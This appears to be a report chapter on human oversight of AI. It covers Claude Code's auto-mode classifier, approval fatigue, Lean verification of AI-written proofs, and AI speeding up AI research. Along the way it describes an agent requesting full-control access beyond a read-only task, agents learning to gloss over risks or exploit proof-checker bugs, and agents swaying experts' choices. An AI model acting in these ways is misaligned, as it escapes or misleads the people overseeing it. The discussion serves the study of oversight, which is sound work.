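Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for team customers and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans. On 22 October the company announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans within a week. By early December it was also the default for other customers using a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

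The stated reason for replacing permission prompts matches the argument that review limits speed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's own blog, describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. At the self-driving car company Nuro, agents work overnight and leave finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Nobody is on the loop while the agents work, but a person still decides whether to accept the code.

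For many users the change may have increased control. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of prompts, were switching off every check. About 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. A classifier that catches most dangerous commands is a clear improvement on having no prompts, which is how a quarter of Claude Code sessions started. It could still be a step backwards from a developer who examines every command, as Anthropic acknowledged in March.

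If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. The developer then sees a few requests when something has probably gone wrong, instead of hundreds of routine ones.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is weak because a developer who hasn't seen a prompt for weeks has to remember to switch modes, and may be out of practice when she does. An organisation can enforce review by always requiring a person's approval for certain tools, and administrators can also turn auto mode off. Such rules are preset limits, like those in trading, and they let someone who isn't in the middle of a task decide when the agent must ask.

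### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users had given up manual approval before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. The share was over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions.

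Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users who had completed only about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening. In this report's terms, that is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

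This is the best evidence in any of the cases so far that monitoring can be active, but it doesn't establish how well the monitoring works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting. When they did interrupt, it was most often to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. Users therefore seem to interrupt mainly to get better work out of the agent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

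An interruption can't undo an action that has already taken effect, but in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. If software could reliably identify those actions, a developer would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions and could read them all. Anthropic's figure is a rough estimate because an AI model judged each action in isolation.

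The agent can also involve the person again by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful but can't replace a check, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with the testers supports it. Regulators could instead require evidence that whatever replaces approval catches more than approval does.

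### How overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from approval fatigue. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think the design of current agents makes good oversight nearly impossible, and that designers should treat the reviewer's attention as seriously as the agent's abilities.

They trace this to the demands of the job. Users of an agent are trying to get their own work done while judging whether each step is correct, safe and in line with the plan. The information they need is long, technical and scattered, and it arrives faster than they can read it. Under this load, people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Since the shortcuts usually work, users practise careful analysis less and less, and become worse at it.

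Training could make the problem permanent. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an AI system did well. Suppose an agent produces two plans, one that states an awkward risk and one that glosses over it in confident prose. An alert reviewer questions the second plan, but a tired one approves it and sends the first back. If those approvals go into training, the next version will write more plans that gloss over risks, even if nobody intends it, and those plans are even harder to review properly. An agent might also learn which parts of its work people rarely inspect.

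Mitchell and colleagues infer that this loop is possible from related findings, including evidence that people prefer systems that flatter them. The worry is plausible, and it gives developers a reason to check approvals independently before training on them. If users approve 97 percent of prompts, many without reading them, the approvals contain very little information about which actions were good.

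### The remedies and how they might fare

Their paper lists about twenty remedies, of which four bear most directly on the figures above.

Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, but an Anthropic experiment from October gives reason to doubt how much this protects them. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used an agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly told the agent to argue for a randomly chosen one. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Even those who had already stated a preference switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent argued for the other option.

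TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly objects that following a sound argument for a defensible option doesn't mean giving up one's judgement. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was also weaker. But 77 percent of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in their own explanations, and only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. If analysts wrote down their own opinion first, there would at least be a record of what the agent had changed, which they might not notice.

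Organisations could also plant errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, and it revealed a weakness that months of approval records had left uncertain. Planted errors would also make mistakes more common, giving reviewers some reason to keep looking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

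The testers' results suggest a limit to how much rotating people between tasks can improve oversight through permission prompts. Even when fresh, the testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, so perfect rotation would still leave about five in six unstopped.

Regular practice without AI probably wouldn't have helped the testers much on its own. They failed to stop commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, which looks more like inattention than lack of skill. Practice should matter more for reviewing plans and finished code, where the reviewer has to know what good work looks like.

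Better reviewers could still be worth having where the stakes are high. If these measures helped people catch half of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the two checks together would stop 94.5 percent, and 58 would get through.

### Three objections

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they come, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The usage data support both sides. Experienced users interrupt more, which is a kind of adaptation, but they also approve more actions automatically.

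They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that reading an explanation uses attention that is already running out, and that a fluent explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. No interface can make up for a workload that is too large. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that the form of the information matters. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve, without scrutiny, four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands.

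The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no such system exists yet, that laws require oversight now, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving those preferences are too tired to notice problems.

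These replies don't fully answer the challenge from auto mode, which uses a separate classifier that doesn't tire to check the agent, and so doesn't rely on the agent being reliable. The paper supports automated checks as a supplement to human review, but for routine commands the evidence now suggests that the classifier should do most of the checking and people should supplement it. People would then need to oversee the classifier by testing it with planted errors and deciding what it must never allow.

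### Whether reviewing plans is erosion

The end of command-by-command approval counts as erosion under the definition used here, because it removes a human check. The case is unusual because people seem to have kept a more substantial check elsewhere. In the sessions behind Anthropic's June study, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

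There are good reasons to have a person review the plan. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so a developer can compare it with what she wanted, which she knows better than any classifier. She also makes one decision instead of a hundred. In experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone only where people were better than the AI, and people are more likely to have that advantage in judging the purpose of a project than in checking the syntax of a command.

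But the 39 percent measures how often developers rejected plans, not how often they caught flaws. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design or has changed her mind, and still approve one with a dangerous flaw. The October experiment also gives reason to worry about plan review, because the agent swayed the analysts while they were making this kind of choice between reasonable approaches.

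A good plan also doesn't guarantee good execution. In one incident Anthropic reports, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Nobody would have objected to a plan to set up read-only access. The classifier stopped the action because it went beyond the request. Plan review can therefore replace approval of each command only if something else checks the agent's actions against what the person agreed to.

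On this evidence, approving plans is a better use of people than approving commands, provided an automated check covers the execution and a person still approves the few irreversible actions. It is hard to say how much better until someone plants errors in plans and counts how many reviewers catch. The advantage may also depend on plans being fairly rare. A developer running ten agents at once could have fifty plans to approve in a day, and fifty prompts were enough to cut the testers' catch rate to 5 percent.

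## AI-written proofs and discoveries: checking what no one foresaw

A developer can judge a coding agent's plan because she knows what she wanted. A mathematician who asks an AI to settle an open problem doesn't know the answer, and she may not recognise a correct one when she sees it. Whether people can control what AI invents depends on four separate questions:

- Foresight: can people tell in advance what the AI will produce?
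- Understanding: can they follow why it works?
- Verification: can they establish that it is correct?
- Governance: can they decide who gets it and how they may use it?

The answers can differ for the same result. Suppose an AI finds the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Nobody could have said in advance what they were, but anyone with a laptop can multiply them to confirm that they are right. The factors come with no argument, so there is little to understand. And if the number protects a bank's messages, checking the multiplication does not stop whoever has the factors from reading those messages.

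### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goal. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone could predict every decision of an AI that is smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the AI, which contradicts the assumption.

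The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, or they could have played at its level. But they had good reason to expect it to win. Yudkowsky calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who had trouble writing about characters much smarter than himself. As a system gets better at something, people become less sure what it will do but more sure of the outcome.

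Chess ratings show how far apart the two predictions can be. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below her opponent can expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

If a player is rated 800 Elo points below her opponent, her expected score is 1/101, so she can be almost certain that she won't win. If she can also guess each of her opponent's moves with 60 percent accuracy, her chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is 0.6^40, or about one in 750 million.

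Yampolskiy's argument applies only to predicting every decision a system makes. A weak chess player can still foresee many of a strong player's moves, such as retaking a queen, and knows that a chess program won't move a bishop like a knight. Preset limits depend on predictions about what a system won't do. A trading firm doesn't know what its software will order next, but if its hard block works, it knows the order won't exceed the block.

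The argument also concerns only what people know beforehand. A player who has lost can often review the game and see why the winning moves worked, and a referee can confirm a checkmate without being able to play well. So people may still be able to understand or verify a result they could not have predicted.

Yudkowsky's confidence about outcomes is reassuring only if people know what the system is trying to achieve and want it to succeed. The rules of chess define winning, but most research has no definition of success that exact. Mathematics is the main exception, because a proof either follows from the axioms or doesn't.

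### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other subjects, produced largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims in others.

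OpenAI could reasonably expect its model to solve some problems, but it could hardly have predicted which ones. The model failed on thousands of others, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed these itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. The company didn't reply when Scientific American asked about this.

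Experts can also be wrong about the answer. Later that month OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who correctly predicted that a strong AI would settle the question might well have expected a proof.

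Nobody could referee 722 manuscripts quickly. One careful referee who spent a month on each would need 60 years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of them in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed notable and that a computer had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician was overwhelmed just reading the list of summaries, which ran to about 40 pages.

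Human review would therefore have severely limited the speed of this work if there were no other way to check it. But about 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually leave out steps that they expect a reader to fill in, and those steps can contain mistakes. In the programming language Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof without gaps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

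Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a tiny example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. A person sets the challenge of finding a whole number called "large" and proving that it is greater than 37. The person writes the statement but leaves the number and the proof blank. A solver might fill them in like this:

```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
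```

The first line chooses 38. The second states that 37 is less than the chosen number, and "by decide" makes Lean prove this by calculation. If the solver had chosen 36, Lean would have rejected the proof. A companion program called Comparator checks that the solver has proved the theorem set in the challenge and hasn't swapped it for an easier one.

The person who set this challenge didn't have to foresee the solution 38. Other numbers, such as 39 or a million, would have worked just as well. Verification can replace foresight because people decide in advance what a solution must satisfy, much as they would set a limit, and the kernel enforces those conditions even on solutions that nobody imagined.

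A kernel also applies the same test to the millionth line of a proof as to the first, whereas the testers who reviewed permission prompts for Anthropic grew tired.

A proof checker can have bugs, however. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An AI rewarded for accepted proofs might find and exploit such a bug. The usual defence is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. But the researcher who found the July bug showed that one proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in a second checker. The developers have since fixed the second bug too.

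Formal checking used to be far too expensive for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to translate into Lean. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. On 8 September OpenAI had announced a 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. At Cook's rate, people would have needed

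166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

to formalise it. OpenAI's system took 17, after spending 88 on the solution itself. These are hours on the clock and may hide a great deal of computing, so the comparison is loose, but even a much smaller saving would have changed what people can afford to check.

### Whether it is the right theorem

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem in the code, but it can't confirm that this is the theorem people had in mind.

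Buzzard's Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, the natural numbers. But Lean's ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

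That mistake would be noticed, because a false statement has no correct proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of a worthless statement.

The October release had milder mismatches. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

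Someone who knows Lean can often compare a formal statement with the original in minutes, but the statement may depend on a long chain of definitions. The company Axiom has used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. He considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong version of such an intricate theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove.

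In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but expect that a rushed one would more likely "do lasting damage". A wrong definition is one obvious source of such damage, because every theorem that uses it inherits the mistake.

The written paper can also differ from the code even when both state the same theorem. In one test by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, the theorem was that

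x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The theorem is true, but the researchers supplied a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked a chatbot to translate this argument into Lean. It instead returned a correct proof using the factors (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, which established the theorem but not the researchers' argument.

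They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. At one step, for example, the paper states a stronger estimate than the closest one in the Lean code. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but a mathematician borrowing a step from the paper can't assume the Lean code verifies it.

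Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their result covers every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing. It rules out a program that always translates correctly, but it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular statement.

### Five physicists and a million lines of code

A group of physicists had to do this for the Yang–Mills problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined and that it predicts no massless particles. According to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), the company's model wrote a proof of the first part, existence, on 9 September and finished the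 Lean version on 16 October.

OpenAI asked five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to assess its proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code, about a million lines of it, corresponded to the problem, and left the kernel to check the logic. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. In their own report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they complained that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier human work it builds on.

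This was a good division of labour. The five people in the loop checked only the proof's conclusion, which they could compare with a problem they knew well. They could not have checked every step of such a proof in two weeks.

Even so, the meaning of the result is disputed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence". Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about the limit's properties. Woit says OpenAI proved only this weak form, so its claim to have solved part of the problem is misleading. But Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that description with the physicist Edward Witten, sits on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten calls the result a "very important milestone". The objection therefore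 isn't obviously decisive. Lean can't settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that the theorem in the code is true.

Claude's counterexample of 2 December was easier to state precisely. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the motion carries nothing out of. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of motion, must have such a subspace in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary space. Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones, zero and the whole space. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction joins larger and larger finite spaces, with small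 adjustments that make it possible to pass to the infinite case.

Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so a proof about Banach spaces would not have been new. An outside audit by Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), then traced the definitions in the code and confirmed that they concern Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof on their own machine and ran it through three kernels, all of which accepted it.

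### Proofs that people can't follow

The major results of the second half of 2026 differ enormously in how much a person would have to read:

| Result | Announced | Written for people | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | July | One formula | Not needed |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | 166 pages | Yes |
| Yang–Mills existence | 26 October | 1,147 pages | About 1 million lines |
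| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | None with the announcement | About 17 million lines |
| Counterexample on invariant subspaces | 2 December | 5 pages | Yes |

The Jacobian conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial function if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A counterexample must have that constant determinant and send two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. Mathematicians had failed to find one since 1939. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found one with Claude, and it fits into a single social media post, as SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains. Anyone who can calculate a determinant and evaluate the function at two points can check it.

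The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is at the other extreme. Alpöge, again working with Claude, announced it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean because a printed version would have been too long for anyone to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. The theorem is proved, though no person has read the whole proof.

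The loan officer in the opening example no longer understood the bank's software and needed another way to check its output. A proof checker provides such a way for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians had used one to check proofs they didn't fully understand before AI could write such proofs. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs and asked for help. According to slides from a Lean presentation (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

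Researchers can also build on a theorem they don't understand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that once a lemma (a smaller result used in larger proofs) is in Lean's library, people can reuse it without worrying about whether an AI hallucinated it.

Still, mathematicians mostly want to know why something is true, because the reasons suggest what to try next. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes how a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among the October papers. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the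 papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

This loss may be partly reversible. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code being released, outside groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from it. Such explanations can be wrong, like the paper that didn't match its own Lean code, but readers at least start from a theorem they know to be true.

Checking a proof with a kernel does not show whether the result matters. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture "tells us essentially nothing", because it shows only that one unusual polynomial exists. Buzzard picked seven papers out of 30, and somebody has to make the same kind of selection among the rest.

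### Where there is no proof checker

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A chemist can't prove from axioms that a new compound is safe, and has to test it. A trial like MASAI takes years to test one change in how hospitals read breast scans.

If AI speeds up ideas more than it speeds up tests, untested ideas should pile up, and a survey offers some evidence of this. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are scientists' impressions, and a longer list of good ideas isn't bad in itself. But someone must now choose which ideas to test while knowing less about where each came from, and the researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving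 to testing and checking.

Software security falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily people can check an AI's findings. If an AI reports a flaw and supplies an input that makes the program crash, a programmer can confirm it by running the program on that input. Repairing the flaw takes longer, because the maintainer has to find the cause and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent had a recorded fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the reports were probably recent, and the ledger may miss some repairs, but such a wide gap suggests that maintainers can't keep up.

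Biology can also have a clear test, though a slower one. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested 302 designs in the laboratory, and 16, about 5 percent, produced working viruses. They couldn't tell beforehand which designs would work.

Failed designs did them little harm, since these viruses don't infect people. But while Lean can check a wrong proof without any harm, testing a designed virus means making it. If a design might be dangerous, the test itself is a risk, and people need some foresight before they run it. The developers of the AI models used in this work had supplied some by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This preset limit on what the models learn doesn't require anyone to predict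 a particular genome.

People can therefore rely on checking an AI's result, without having foreseen it, where they can state exactly what counts as success and can test for it safely before anyone relies on the result. An AI's proposal for a new pension system would fail on both counts. People disagree about what makes a pension system good, and its mistakes might take 30 years to appear, by which time millions of people would have planned their lives around the system.

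### Who decides what happens to a correct result

Proving a result correct doesn't give people control over it. At first, the company whose model found it decides whether to release it. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI and its committee kept the written proof private because the committee wanted to be convinced before releasing it. Woit argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this let the company's claims circulate for a month while outsiders had no way to challenge them. OpenAI had also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. When the committee released the material, Woit objected that the theory it described lacked a Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires.

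An independent advisory group that OpenAI had set up called for immediate release. The group had already urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and to avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The advice is sensible, but the group cannot enforce it.

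Credit is also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, and they alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work. If they can't, they may keep their best ideas away from AI and risk falling behind colleagues who use it.

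These disputes mostly concern fairness and haste, but a correct result can also be dangerous. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on the computing, which a government or a large criminal group could easily afford if it had such a model. Verifying such a result adds to the danger, because an attacker would much rather have a confirmed weakness than one that might be a mistake.

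Publishing the weakness would let defenders start repairs, but it would also tell attackers where to look. Keeping it secret would give maintainers time, but another AI may find the same weakness a week later. Choosing well requires a rough idea of how long repairs will take and how soon others will find the weakness. A proof checker cannot provide these forecasts.

Human-in-command oversight normally includes the power to withdraw a system. OpenAI could withdraw its three mistaken papers, and nobody had a reason to keep using them. Withdrawing a correct paper would not have stopped people from using the result, because everyone who had read it would still know it. People are in command of discoveries mainly before publication, when they decide which problems to give an AI and who sees the answers. This includes discoveries about how to build more capable AI.

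## AI that does AI research: attempts to keep people in command

An AI that helps build a better AI is helping to create the next system that people will have to oversee. It may write its successor's training data, the tests the successor must pass and the software that monitors it, so an error that people miss in one model can weaken the checks on the next. By contrast, when a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the mistake doesn't affect how the bank checks the next application.

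Suppose developers have an 80 percent chance of catching a hidden flaw each time they check a model, and a flaw they miss passes to the next model. The flaw has a 0.8 percent chance of surviving three checks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so repeated checking helps. But if the flawed model also helps write the later checks, and the catch rate falls to 60 and then 40 percent, that chance rises to 4.8 percent (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6). A proof checker can't rule out such a flaw, because nobody has written down exactly what would make a model safe.

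In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round leaves people less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build the next. An eight-week safety test fits between models that arrive six months apart, but not six weeks apart. AI could speed up the tests, but people would then depend on AI for the check as well.

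### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at level 4 in 26 percent of the research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

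Going from level 3 to level 4 resembles a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. In six months, Anthropic made that move for a quarter of its research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on Anthropic's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

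Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The earlier formula for the limits on a speed-up can roughly reconcile this with a doubling of progress. If 45 percent of the work still runs at its old pace and the rest goes 12 times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

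Some of that 45 percent is presumably human judgement, but some is probably time spent waiting for experiments to run, which dropping human review would not shorten.

METR also tracks how difficult a task public models can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours. METR also cautions, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its test tasks are "cleaner" than most real work.

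Progress on real work is less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to serve a finished model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do inside a company. Even so, the agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled in seven months, from 23 percent in March.

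AI models still fall furthest short in judgement. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

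People therefore still have an advantage in deciding what to study and how to test it, the same abilities that overseeing research requires. The advantage may not last long. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them judge each other's research without human checks.

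### Supervising code that people don't write

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, thinks people can supervise code they do not write. Senior engineers have long done this with junior colleagues' code by agreeing on the design, reading the parts that matter most and testing the result. Developers who review Claude Code's plans do something similar.

The quantity of code makes human review difficult. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this overstates the productivity gain, since more lines are not always better. But a reviewer has to read every line, useful or not. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to review eight times as much at the same pace.

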